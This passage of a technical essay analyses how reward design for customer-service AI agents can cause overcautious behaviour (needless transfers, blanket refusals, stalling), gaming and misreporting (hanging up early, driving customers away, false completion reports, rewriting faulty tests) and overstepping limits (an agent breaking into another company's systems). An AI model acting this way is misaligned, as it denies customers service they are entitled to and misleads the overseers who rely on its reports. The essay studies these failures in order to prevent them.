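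Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that took the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the stated cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then followed the rule in 98% to 100% of cases, including on film choices, which were not in the training data. It also handled cost ratios from 2 to 50, so an operator could in principle change the stated cost of a transfer in the prompt without retraining the model.

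Without the signal, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model had learned to apply the rule, and its arithmetic was still right, but it had not learned to judge its own accuracy and made up a figure, usually 75% to 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well it judged its accuracy, because at some cost ratios the estimate hardly affects the choice. At a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, so almost any plausible estimate leads to a transfer, and at a ratio of 2 almost any estimate leads to action. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

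A service agent rarely receives such a signal. An operator could supply one from past results, such as the share of similar cancellations the agent handled correctly. The experiments used single yes-or-no predictions with no customer who could object, so they don't show whether this would work in a conversation.

### Transfers under pressure

Objections from customers have a large effect on how often agents transfer them. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built simulated customers who are harder to serve than the usual ones. Some add three requests that the agent's tools cannot fulfil. Others lose patience when the agent reports a failure or takes too long, and then insult, threaten or hurry it. In an early experiment, three agents each attempted 60 τ-bench tasks four times with each kind of customer. The table gives the number of transfers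 in each set of 240 dialogues.

| Customer | GPT-4.1-mini | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 17 | 16 | 27 |
| With impossible requests | 58 | 39 | 78 |
| Impatient | 87 | 54 | 75 |

The impatient customers give the clearest evidence of reflexive escalation. They had the same tasks as the cooperative customers, so no more of their cases needed a human at the outset. Yet GPT-4.1-mini made 70 more transfers, in effect handing over an additional 29% of the dialogues because of how the customer behaved. The figures for impossible requests are harder to interpret, because a policy may allow a transfer when a request is beyond the agent's tools, and the counts do not separate these transfers from needless ones. But customers who made impossible requests also had the original task, which is left undone if the agent transfers them before dealing with it.

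Because of these results, Shim and colleagues removed the transfer tool from their main experiments, along with the 8 of 165 tasks that should end in a transfer. This let them study other weaknesses, but their main success rates describe only agents that cannot transfer a case. They ran the 8 tasks separately, four times each. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 93.8% of these dialogues whether the customers were cooperative or impatient, so its greater readiness to transfer did not improve its success rate where a transfer was right.

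An agent may also give in when it has no doubt about the policy. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ²-bench with customers who insist on a bad suggestion. In one airline dialogue, a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent checks the reservation, sees that the policy forbids a refund and says so. The customer asks whether the agent is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor. The agent notes in its private reasoning that it cannot override the policy and that further argument would be unhelpful, then transfers the customer.

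The airline policy allows a transfer only for requests the agent can't handle, and this agent could refuse the request itself. It was already sure of the answer, so the threshold rule would favour refusing at any positive transfer cost. Better estimates of p would not have prevented this transfer. The agent needed to stand by its correct refusal and explain it.

In these tests, the agents' private reasoning recognised the policy constraint or the flaw in the customer's suggestion in about 92% of cases. But in 23–34% of those cases, the three Gemini models tested never told the customer. When customers were insistent, instructing the models to expect pressure and defend their reasoning cut this share from 15–26% to 8–10%.

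The same instruction reduced the drop in airline performance under insistent customers from 52% or 53% to between 16% and 29%, depending on the model. These figures cover every kind of failure, including cases where the agent followed the bad suggestion, so they do not measure how many transfers the instruction prevented. Wu and colleagues give the dialogue about the landed flight as an example of a transfer that happened despite the instruction.

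Strong recent models make the same mistake with milder customers. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) sorted GPT-5.2's failures on airline and retail tasks into 16 kinds, including unnecessary escalation. In their retail example, the agent has already submitted an exchange with the price difference refunded to PayPal when the customer asks for a gift card instead. The agent correctly explains that it can process only one exchange per order, but transfers the case when the customer calls this unfair and asks again. Kantharuban and Mueller also found that simulated customers distort the mix of failures seen with real people, including the share of unnecessary escalations.

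Needless transfers are not always a common cause of failure. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) attributes only 1 of GPT-5-mini's 11 failures on 20 telecom tasks from τ²-bench to a premature transfer, and 4 to the agent never trying the right fix.

### A transfer that only looked needless

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, describes a dialogue that resembles reflexive escalation. A customer of a fictional shop asks for a refund for a headset whose left ear cuts out. The customer bought it 16 days earlier, within the 30-day refund window. The agent confirms the customer's identity from an email and a billing address, then declines to issue the refund and says that a supervisor will have to review the case.

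The policy required this transfer to a supervisor. The customer's record contained a critical risk level, a watchlist flag and notes about past refunds, and customers with such a record do not qualify for a direct refund. The agent's mistake was listing the risk flags to the customer after reminding itself not to reveal them. It then reported that it had kept them private.

Someone who saw only that the customer was verified and within the refund window would call this transfer needless. A grader that penalised it would teach the agent to pay refunds that the policy forbids. The customer cannot judge the transfer either, since the agent must not mention the reason. Whoever labels such a task needs the full policy and the customer's record.

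### Where handing over helps

A bank's tests show that an agent can reliably recognise some cases that need a human. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NatWest that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and decides which team should deal with them. A separate language model watches for signs that the automated chat should stop, such as a customer who wants to end it or seems vulnerable. When it detects one, it directs the customer to another route, such as a specialist team's phone line. This model's precision and recall both exceeded 90% in the main handoff scenarios.

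The test used a set of trigger phrases, which are probably easier to recognise than the same signs in a live conversation. The triggers also concern the customer's wishes and condition, so the result does not show whether an agent can tell which refunds it can handle. Atreya and colleagues prompted their models and did not train them with a violation penalty, so nothing in their set-up rewarded the agent for getting rid of difficult cases. Giving the handoff decision to a separate model may also be useful in training, because the agent that would have to do the work no longer decides alone whether to pass it on.

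Giving agents a way to escalate can also prevent worse shortcuts. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. A coding agent in this position may reward hack, for instance by writing the expected outputs directly into its program or editing the tests. Gomez varied whether the agent had a tool for reporting the fault and whether it had a written policy against reward hacking. Each condition covered 360 attempts.

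| Condition | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Agents solved about the same share of problems with neither the reporting tool nor the policy (50.6%) as with both (52.5%). They used the tool in 16.4% of attempts when they had only the tool, and in 26.4% when they also had the policy. In 153 of the 154 reports, the agent named the actual fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in more than half of its attempts with both measures and solved as many problems as before.

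These agents could report a fault and keep working, whereas a transfer in customer service usually ends the agent's part in the case. This difference probably explains much of why reporting did not reduce the number of solved problems. It also suggests giving service agents a tool to ask an employee a question or flag a doubtful rule while continuing with the rest of the request.

The experiment does not show how often agents would report faults that don't exist, because all the problems in the four conditions had faulty tests, and Gomez used sound problems only in runs without the reporting tool. The prompt also told the agents that escalating was always preferable to gaming the tests, so part of the effect may come from that advice. The experiment had only nine faulty problems, and two Gemini models accounted for all the hacking that remained with both measures in place.

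Gomez's method works without retraining, but OpenAI has proposed a similar change to training. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test that included impossible tasks, OpenAI suggested rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. For a service agent, the equivalent would be full reward for transferring a case it really cannot resolve.

### What a transfer should cost in training

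The price of a needless transfer should reflect the operator's costs. If a completed task earns 1, an error −λ and a needless transfer t, the agent should act when

p > (λ + t)/(1 + λ).

With an error penalty of λ = 3 and a transfer reward of t = 0, the confidence threshold for acting is 75%, which is right when an error does four times as much harm as a transfer. The threshold is also 75% with λ = 1 and t = 0.5. With t = 1, it is 100% for any penalty, so an agent has no reason to risk acting when it can get full reward by transferring the case.

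Although the two ways of reaching 75% lead to the same rule, t = 0 is safer under GRPO. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four fail harmlessly and two transfer an eligible request. At t = 0, all four earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the group. At t = 0.1, the transfers get an advantage of +1 and the failed attempts get −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Even a small reward for transferring eligible requests can therefore teach an agent that rarely succeeds to transfer every request.

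Even when t is 0, the penalty can still lead an agent to transfer requests rather than attempt them. The weak agent from the earlier example had a break-even penalty of 0.75, so at λ = 3 it would earn more by transferring every eligible request than by attempting any. A cap on total transfers would force some attempts but would not ensure that the right cases reach a human.

The agent's best choice also depends on the reward for a false denial. Suppose the agent assigns probability e to a request being eligible. Completing an eligible request or refusing an ineligible one earns 1, a wrong write call earns −3, and a transfer earns 0. The table shows the best choice for three values of the false-denial reward.

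| Reward for a false denial | Refuse | Transfer | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e below 80% | never | e above 80% |
| −1 | e below 50% | e from 50% to 75% | e above 75% |
| −3 | e below 25% | e from 25% to 75% | e above 75% |

If a false denial is penalized no more than a needless transfer, an unsure agent should never transfer, because a refusal has at least a chance of being right. A developer who penalizes transfers but not false denials would therefore replace reflexive escalation with blanket denial. False denials should carry the larger penalty, which also serves customers, since a transferred customer can still get the refund while a wrongly refused one may leave.

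No fixed transfer penalty is right at all times. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical study of agents who try to solve a problem before passing it to an expert, finds that the best transfer rule can depend on the queue and on whether an expert is free. If a busy period doubles the time lost to a transfer from 10 to 20 minutes, while an error still loses 40, the confidence an agent needs to keep a case falls from 75% to 50%. A model trained on many stated penalty ratios, like the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, might be able to adapt to such changes.

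#### When a transfer should earn full reward

A transfer should earn the same reward as a completed task when the policy requires it, as it did for the customer with the risk flags and would for Mia after the first leg of her trip. The grader should also check that the agent looked up the facts that make the transfer necessary, completed any part of the request that the policy lets it handle before transferring, and called the transfer tool.

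*SCOPE* (2026) contains a grading rule that penalises both needless and missing transfers. A language model judges, in separate prompts, whether the conversation warranted a transfer and whether the agent's last reply made one, and the agent passes if the two answers match. Merely giving out a phone number does not count as a transfer. An agent that wrongly refuses an eligible request would still pass, because it was right not to transfer the customer, so the rule has to be used alongside a check that the agent completed the task.

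The grader should judge the need for a transfer from the facts at the start of the dialogue. In another retail case from Kantharuban and Mueller, a customer wants to change both an item and the delivery address of an order. The agent changes the item first, which locks the order, and then transfers the customer because it can no longer change the address. By then a transfer is the best option left, but the agent created the need for it, so giving full reward would leave the mistake unpenalized.

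User simulators can also distort the reward. In all eight simulator errors that Barres and colleagues examined in telecom dialogues, the agent offered a transfer and the simulator ended the conversation before the agent could call the transfer tool. If the task required a transfer, the agent would fail despite making the right decision. Such dialogues should not count as missed transfers in training.

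A customer who refuses a transfer makes the shortcut less useful. *EVA-Bench* can instruct its simulated callers to decline a transfer and ask the agent to handle the problem itself. The agent then has to try something else or fail the call. Developers should use such callers only for tasks that the agent can resolve, because otherwise the agent would learn to keep a customer who needs a human.

A penalty for losing angry customers can also encourage needless transfers. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a dialogue earns −1 if the simulated customer becomes dissatisfied and leaves before the agent has finished the task. Singh and colleagues use this signal to select example dialogues for fine-tuning. If a developer used it as a reward in reinforcement learning and gave needless transfers 0, an agent facing an angry customer would score higher on average by transferring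 at once, unless it was more likely to finish the task than to lose the customer. The developer could counter this by giving the same angry customer an eligible request in one training task, an ineligible one in another and one that needs a human in a third, so that the customer's anger no longer predicts whether a transfer earns the reward.

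## Ending the conversation early

A customer whose conversation ends early may have to start again, whereas a transferred customer can still get help. Transfers and early endings both benefit a penalised agent because they stop the dialogue before anything else can go wrong. The agent can end the conversation early by sending a closing message, using a hang-up tool if the developer provides one, or making the simulated customer leave.

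### What the remaining turns are worth

Suppose success is worth 1, the agent has a 50% chance of it, and 12 turns remain at a cost of 0.05 each. Continuing then earns

0.5 × 1 − 12 × 0.05 = −0.1

on average. Hanging up earns 0, so the agent does better by hanging up. At 0.02 per turn, continuing earns 0.26. With a chance of success p and T turns to go, the break-even cost is p/T per turn, or about 0.042 here.

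A developer can create an incentive to end conversations early without penalizing turns directly. If an agent commits an average of 0.02 violations per turn, a penalty of λ = 2.5 per violation lowers its reward by an average of 0.05 per turn.

An agent's incentive to continue can change during the dialogue, because it depends only on the turns remaining and the chance of success. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.05 per turn, an agent with eight turns left and a 50% chance of success earns 0.1 on average by continuing. If the customer then gets confused and the chance drops to 30%, continuing earns −0.1 on average. An agent trained this way would tend to abandon the customers who are hardest to help.

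Ineligible requests strengthen the incentive to hang up. Under an end-state check, an agent that hangs up immediately scores 1, while one that first spends four turns looking up the booking and explaining the refusal scores only 0.92 at a penalty of 0.02 per turn. Any per-turn penalty therefore favours hanging up on these requests.

No published training run isolates early ending by service agents, so the arithmetic shows which behaviour a reward favours but not how often agents learn it.

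### Turn costs in earlier dialogue research

Researchers charged dialogue systems for each turn long before language models could use tools. Barzilay (2004), in *Dialogue Systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, works through a system that asks a caller for a day and a month. Each turn costs w_t, each misheard value w_e and each value left blank w_f. If p is the chance of mishearing a value, two of the possible strategies cost

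say goodbye at once: w_t + 2w_f

ask for the date, then close: 2w_t + 2p·w_e.

With w_t = 1, w_f = 3 and w_e = 10, saying goodbye at once incurs a lower total penalty than asking for the day and month together if p exceeds 25%. Asking for them separately takes another turn, and it incurs a lower penalty than an immediate goodbye only if it brings the error rate below 20%. A higher penalty for blank values would raise both thresholds.

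In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) released a simulated customer who books cinema tickets. A dialogue succeeded only if the agent answered all the customer's questions and booked the right tickets within a turn limit. It failed even if the agent correctly said that no suitable ticket existed. If each turn is penalized, an agent in that situation does best to end the conversation as soon as possible, since it cannot succeed.

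Two other papers describe agents trained with adapted versions of this simulator and a penalty for each turn. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), the agent lost 0.1 per turn, gained up to 2 for success and lost 1 for failure. In *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent lost 1 per turn, gained 120 for success and lost 60 for failure.

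If hanging up counts as failure under the 2017 scheme, an agent with a 50% chance of success and 12 turns to go expects a reward of 18 if it continues and −60 if it hangs up. It should continue whenever its chance of success exceeds 7%. Without the failure penalty, the threshold would still be only 10%, because the reward for success offset the penalties for 120 turns. Under the 2016 scheme, that reward offset at most 20 turns, so the failure penalty mattered more. With nine turns to go, it lowered the threshold from 45% to 30%. A developer who keeps a per-turn penalty but scores failures as 0 loses this protection against early hang-ups.

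Short dialogues may also be a poor goal in themselves. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (Shimoyama, Morimura et al., 2023) points out that offering an alternative may be better than ending the conversation when nothing in the database matches what the customer wants.

### When the simulated customer leaves first

The user simulator can also end a conversation early on its own. In an example from Shim and colleagues, the agent lists the details of a flight booking and asks for confirmation. The customer tells it to go ahead, then ends the conversation before the agent can make the booking. Shim and colleagues added a verifier to their simulators to catch such endings.

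In training, an ending like this lowers the agent's expected reward for asking for consent. Suppose the agent would otherwise complete the task, but with probability x the customer gives consent and leaves before the agent can make the write call. Asking first then earns 1 − x on average. Making the call without asking earns 1 − λ, where λ is the violation penalty, so skipping consent earns more whenever x is greater than λ. With no penalty, skipping consent earns more even if these exits are rare.

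On ineligible requests the error runs the other way: the agent earns 1 even if the customer leaves before it has checked anything.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, rewrote the simulated customer's instructions to stop it from ending conversations too early. They were testing a program that blocks forbidden tool calls, using three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with four attempts per task. The new instructions said that a task is complete only when the agent has reported the actual outcome, not when the customer gives consent. They also told the customer not to write a stop marker in a message that authorises an operation or asks a question.

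Average airline success rose from 74.7% without the blocking program to 81.5% with it. Both sets of runs used the new instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gain. But Palumbo and colleagues did not compare the new instructions with the old ones, so the experiment does not show how many early exits the new instructions prevented.

Other developers have made similar repairs. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model, describes changes to the simulator prompts for the telecom and retail tasks. The telecom prompt forbids the transfer marker until the agent has clearly announced the transfer, which addresses the simulator error that cut off transfers. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) instead writes the tasks so that the customer waits for the agent to confirm each request before moving on or leaving.

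A simulator can also keep a conversation going too long. *ARGUS* (2026) includes an audit for customers who say "Bye" without writing the stop marker or who repeat the same sentence. An agent that has finished its work then faces extra turns, each with a penalty or another chance to violate a rule.

### Customers who leave because of the agent

In some benchmarks, the customer is supposed to leave if the agent behaves badly. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that watch short first-person videos and use tools to help the person who filmed them. In the hard mode, the simulated user may be impatient, mention irrelevant details, or end the conversation if replies are too long or full of code-like text. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 36.2% of tasks in the easy mode and 27.0% in the hard mode. These rates do not separate the effect of early exits from that of the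 other difficulties.

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) counted how often simulated customers gave up on a conversation. Their benchmark contains 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. The customer reveals the details gradually and either accepts a resolution or gives up. In airline complaints, customers gave up in 5% of GPT-5's dialogues and 46% of GPT-4o mini's.

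Guidance on complaint procedure reduced the rate at which customers left early from 11.1% to 2.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 25.5% to 14.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. An agent's conduct therefore affects whether the customer stays, so training could also teach an agent to drive customers away. Developers should grade such an exit as the agent's failure.

The agents in these complaint dialogues also often offered compensation before they understood the problem. If each turn is penalized, an agent could learn to end conversations quickly this way. The customer would leave satisfied, so a count of abandoned conversations would not include these cases.

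To interpret an early-ending rate, a developer has to know who ended each dialogue and why. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stopping reason with every dialogue, including interrupted ones. In training, developers should discard only the dialogues in which the simulator broke its own instructions. If they discarded every dialogue in which the customer left, the agent could escape a bad grade by provoking the customer to leave.

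### Making an unfinished dialogue cost something

One remedy is a fixed penalty for unfinished runs. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained tool-using agents with GRPO and gave −0.5 to any run that did not reach its stop condition, usually because it hit the token limit. They scored only complete runs against a list of yes-or-no criteria for safety and helpfulness. A run that meets a weighted share s of the criteria earns roughly

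2s − 1,

which ranges from −1 to 1.

This penalty discourages endless output, but an agent can also reach the stop condition with a short goodbye, and whether that scores badly depends on the criteria. An agent also has a reason to stall if it expects to meet less than a quarter of the criteria, because a complete run would then score below −0.5, which is worse than running into the limit.

One of the comparison methods had the same −0.5 penalty for unfinished runs, but a safety model scored each complete run 1 or −1. Two Qwen3 models trained this way still scored about 80% on a test of function calling. GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 68.4% to 0%, and it collapsed again with two further training seeds. Loye and colleagues define collapse as mostly repetitive text or missing tool calls. They do not test whether the model was avoiding the −1, but the result shows that penalizing unfinished runs is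 not enough by itself to keep an agent working.

For a service agent, the penalty would have to apply to any dialogue that ends before the agent has resolved the request, properly refused it or made a necessary transfer. In the opening example, hanging up would then earn −0.5 and continuing would earn −0.1. But if a false denial still earned 0 before the per-turn deduction, an agent that wrongly refused in a single turn would earn −0.05, which is better than either. Penalizing only early endings would therefore shift the agent from ending conversations early to blanket denial.

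Another remedy is to give credit only after the agent has told the customer the result. Palumbo and colleagues' definition of completion could serve as a grading rule as well as an instruction to the simulator. An agent that left right after a write call, without telling the customer whether it worked, would get no credit. The grader would have to count an explained refusal as a result, because otherwise an agent could never earn credit for handling an ineligible request.

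The reporting rule also encourages false reports. An agent can say it has cancelled a reservation without making the tool call, and a customer who believes it will leave. The end-state check then gives 0, the same as for an honest failure, but the agent avoids the remaining turns. A program should therefore compare the report with the tool log and penalise a false report more heavily than an admitted failure.

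#### Who may close a dialogue

Developers can also prevent the agent from ending the conversation. In τ-bench and τ²-bench, the simulated customer issues the stop marker. This does little if the customer leaves whenever the agent says goodbye, as the simulated callers in EVA-Bench do, so developers also need to instruct the customer to stay until the request has an outcome.

An agent that cannot hang up without a penalty may stall instead, asking for details it already has until the dialogue reaches the turn limit. This avoids the penalty if reaching the limit counts as neutral. A developer can prevent this by treating dialogues that reach the limit as unfinished and keeping a small penalty for each turn. With a penalty of 0.5 for unfinished dialogues and 0.02 per turn, hanging up earns −0.5, stalling for 12 turns earns −0.74, and continuing with a 50% chance of success earns 0.26 on average.

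Rewarding the agent for each turn would make stalling worse, much as rewarding length made it optimal for the legal model never to commit to an answer. Shimoyama and colleagues studied this problem in a system that helps people find restaurants and hotels. When the reward for each human-like step was always positive, the system could get more reward by repeating a step than by finishing. In their example, it repeatedly asks whether the customer would like to try the same restaurant.

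Their remedy was a large penalty for repeating the same action in the same state, and it worked as well as the more complicated training method it replaced. That system chose from a fixed set of structured actions, so a program could recognise an exact repeat, but a language model can ask the same question in new words. The *ARGUS* audit of simulators uses a looser test that flags repetition adding no new information, and a developer could apply it to the agent. A grader would still have to distinguish a needless question from a second attempt to get a missing booking number.

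### When the agent should be able to leave

Some conversations should end before the user gets what they asked for. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that the two models could end conversations in Anthropic's consumer chat apps in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution, in case the models have morally relevant welfare.

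Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed and no productive exchange seems possible, or when the user explicitly asks it to. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when people might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a chat, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

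Ending a conversation early as a shortcut differs on each of these points. The agent leaves because further turns might lower its reward, it has not tried to resolve the problem, and the customer may lose a refund the policy allows. An operator could adapt Anthropic's rules by requiring the agent to warn the customer and try several times to return to the request before leaving, and by giving the customer another way to pursue it afterward. A grader can check most of these conditions in the transcript. Ordinary anger would not justify ending the conversation, since an angry customer may have an eligible request.

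If an agent earned full reward for ending any abusive conversation, it could gain by provoking a customer whose request was hard to fulfil. To prevent this, the developer can decide before the dialogue starts which simulated customers will be persistently abusive whatever the agent does. The agent then gets full reward for ending only those conversations, and only after the required warning and attempts.

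## Rewards that make compliance depend on finished work

If one shortcut is penalized, an agent may switch to another. For example, a penalty for early endings can make a quick refusal the best choice. A more general remedy is to give credit for compliance only when the agent finishes the task, which includes properly refusing an ineligible request. But an agent that rarely finishes a task will rarely receive this credit, so it has little to learn from.

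### Three formulas on the same four dialogues

Suppose Mia's booking is 21 hours old and the agent handles her request four times. In the first dialogue, it asks for her consent and cancels the right reservation. In the second, it cancels the right reservation without asking. In the third, it refuses. In the fourth, it cancels the wrong reservation without asking. The table gives each dialogue's reward under three formulas, followed in brackets by its GRPO advantage when the four dialogues are treated as one group.

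| Dialogue | Penalty alone, −λv (λ = 0.5) | Success minus penalty, u − λv (λ = 0.5) | Success minus penalty, u − λv (λ = 2) | Compliant success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant success | 0 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.34) | 1 (+1.34) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Success with a violation | −0.5 (−1.00) | 0.5 (+0.45) | −1 (−0.45) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Needless refusal | 0 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.45) | 0 (+0.45) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Failed attempt with a violation | −0.5 (−1.00) | −0.5 (−1.34) | −2 (−1.34) | 0 (−0.58) |

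With a penalty alone, training reinforces the refusal exactly as much as the compliant cancellation, whatever the value of λ.

When the reward is success minus a penalty weighted by λ, a compliant cancellation always scores highest. Cancelling without consent earns more than refusing if λ is below 1, and less if λ is above 1.

If the agent is rewarded only for completing the task while following the rules, training reinforces only the first dialogue. The average reward for attempting an eligible request is then the agent's chance of succeeding within the rules, which cannot be lower than the 0 it gets for refusing. Even the weak agent therefore has a reason to keep trying.

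The drawback is that a harmful mistake lowers the reward no more than a needless refusal does. Suppose an agent carries out permitted cancellations flawlessly but is unsure whether a request is eligible, and puts the probability that it is at e. Its expected reward is e if it acts and 1 − e if it refuses, so it should act whenever e exceeds 50%. Under success minus penalty with λ = 3, the threshold would be 80%. An operator for whom wrong refunds are expensive may find 50% too low.

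#### Where the third formula gives no signal

If each rollout has a chance s of being a compliant success, a group of eight contains none with probability

(1 − s)⁸.

If a group contains no clean success, all eight rewards are 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. The weak agent achieves a clean success in 30% of its attempts, so if it attempts every request, only 6% of groups give no signal. If it attempts one request in ten, its clean success rate, s, falls to 3% and 78% of groups give no signal. The formula does not push an agent towards inaction, but it does little to get an agent that has nearly stopped acting to start again. In groups without a signal, the agent can't even learn that asking for consent is better than not asking.

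*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a similar limit. In one training run, the model earned extra reward for desired behaviours only to the extent that its answers were correct, so it could no longer raise its reward by getting worse at the task. This worked because partly correct answers earned some credit, so the extra reward was available in a meaningful share of rollouts. For tasks where almost every rollout scores 0, it recommends training on example dialogues first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

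Fine-tuning only on runs that complete the task and comply with the rules, as Yu did, has the same gap, because a task with no such runs contributes no examples.

#### When developers add several rewards together

Many developers reward completion and compliance separately and add the results. If each is worth 1, an agent that needlessly refuses a cancellation gets 1 for compliance, and one that cancels without consent gets 1 for completion. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that a model often pursues the easier of two rewards even if the harder one has a larger weight. They propose giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. If compliance is rewarded only when the task is complete, the refusal gets 0, the cancellation without consent 1 and a compliant cancellation 2. In their maths experiments, which rewarded accuracy and short responses, this method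 improved performance on the prioritised goal more than increasing that goal's weight did.

The reward in *ToolRLA* shows why rewards should depend on finished work. It gives up to one point each for correct format, correct tool use and efficiency (using few steps). Under these formulas, a well-formatted reply without any tool calls would earn two of the three points. The trained agent still completed 91% of tasks, perhaps because it had first learned from 4,200 example dialogues. Giving the efficiency point only when tool use is correct would remove the incentive to skip tool calls.

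Giving a second reward only when the task succeeds can also be too abrupt. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to multiplying the two rewards when the task reward is 0 or 1. The two methods differ when the task reward is graded, and in that paper's experiments, hard thresholds led to lower task rewards than multiplication and to overly short responses.

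### Li and Shi's recipe

Li and Shi keep the outcome reward and add a second signal for the path, meaning the individual actions that lead to the outcome. Their recipe has five parts:

1. Normalise the outcome reward and the path signal separately within each group, then combine them.
2. Have a program check each action against the rules and the state of the system just before it. If the action breaks a rule, apply a penalty of −λ to the tokens of that action only.
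3. If the action fulfils an obligation, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, give its tokens a credit of +β.
4. Add a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour early in training.
5. Reduce the path signal gradually, or anneal it, once the agent follows the rules consistently.

Normalising each reward separately preserves differences that GRPO would erase. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two rollouts, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one rollout scores 0 on both, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it scores 1 on one reward or on both. With separate normalisation, scoring 1 on both gives twice the advantage of scoring 1 on only one.

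This does not prevent inaction by itself. In a group where every rollout fails, only the path signal varies, and normalisation scales it to full strength. Applying the penalty to a single action limits the damage, because training makes that action less likely instead of reinforcing every dialogue that avoided it. But this also makes the alternatives more likely, and they include refusing as well as asking for consent. The credit rewards the agent for choosing the compliant alternative.

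When Li and Shi combined rule rewards into one total for the whole rollout, the model needed twice as many episodes to reach the success threshold on a set of multi-stage file tasks.

#### Demonstrations and annealing

A credit has no effect if the agent never tries the compliant action. In another test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The agent never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule, so every method that relied on rewards alone failed. After one demonstration, the agent succeeded on all new versions of the task. A service agent that has stopped making write calls has the same problem, because it never receives the credit for making one correctly.

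Annealing is meant to stop the agent from following rules for their own sake. Without it, the agent in the file tasks drifted towards overly cautious, drawn-out episodes. In theorem proving, where the agent earned credit for real progress on the proof, annealing made no clear difference. A credit for looking up reservations could teach an agent to keep looking them up, much like the drift in the file tasks.

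#### The four design rules

Li and Shi give four rules for choosing a penalty. The right-hand column applies them to customer service.

| Rule | What to avoid |
|---|---|
| Penalise a specific action that a program can verify, never a lack of progress | A penalty for unproductive turns, which an agent can escape by saying goodbye |
| Keep the outcome reward as the main incentive | Training on the number of violations alone |
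| Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action | Penalising cancellations without consent but giving no credit for asking |
| Make sure the agent sometimes takes the compliant action, and that it cannot fake it | A credit for a step the agent never tries, or one based on a language model's opinion |

The warning about language models comes from experiments in which the model judged its own compliance. In a customer-service simulation, this judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Models trained on its verdicts never completed a task, while those trained on a program's verdicts averaged a 33% success rate over three runs. The standard deviation was 47 points, which is what one run with full success and two with none would produce, yet Li and Shi call the program decisive in every run.

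On airline tasks, a model's self-criticism predicted failures better than rules did. But when Li and Shi used it as a training reward, the model's score on the tasks fell from 0.01 to 0. A judge that is useful for finding failures may still be a poor source of reward.

#### The ablation

Li and Shi ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see which ones mattered, on new system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. With the outcome reward alone, agents solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Penalties without the accompanying credit and demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that both solved the tasks and followed the rules. The full method did so consistently over five runs.

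The theorem-proving sweep more directly supports tying credit to finished work. Of the five signals Li and Shi compared, the most consistent gave credit for progress only if the model eventually completed the proof.

The gains did not carry over to the airline tasks. Li and Shi tried rules that ban specific invalid actions, such as changing a basic economy reservation or charging a payment method missing from the customer's profile. With these rules, the average reward rose only from 0.10 to 0.35, below the 0.50 that the outcome reward alone had reached. They think this happened because such rules can show which changes are valid but not which one the customer wants.

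Li and Shi also used early annealing in the runs with rules drawn from the airline's policy, so the choice of rules may not be the only reason these runs avoided the inaction trap.

### Harmful actions, productive actions and finished tasks

*RLVP* also tests the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a database. The table gives averages over five runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

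| | With the penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
| Tasks completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |

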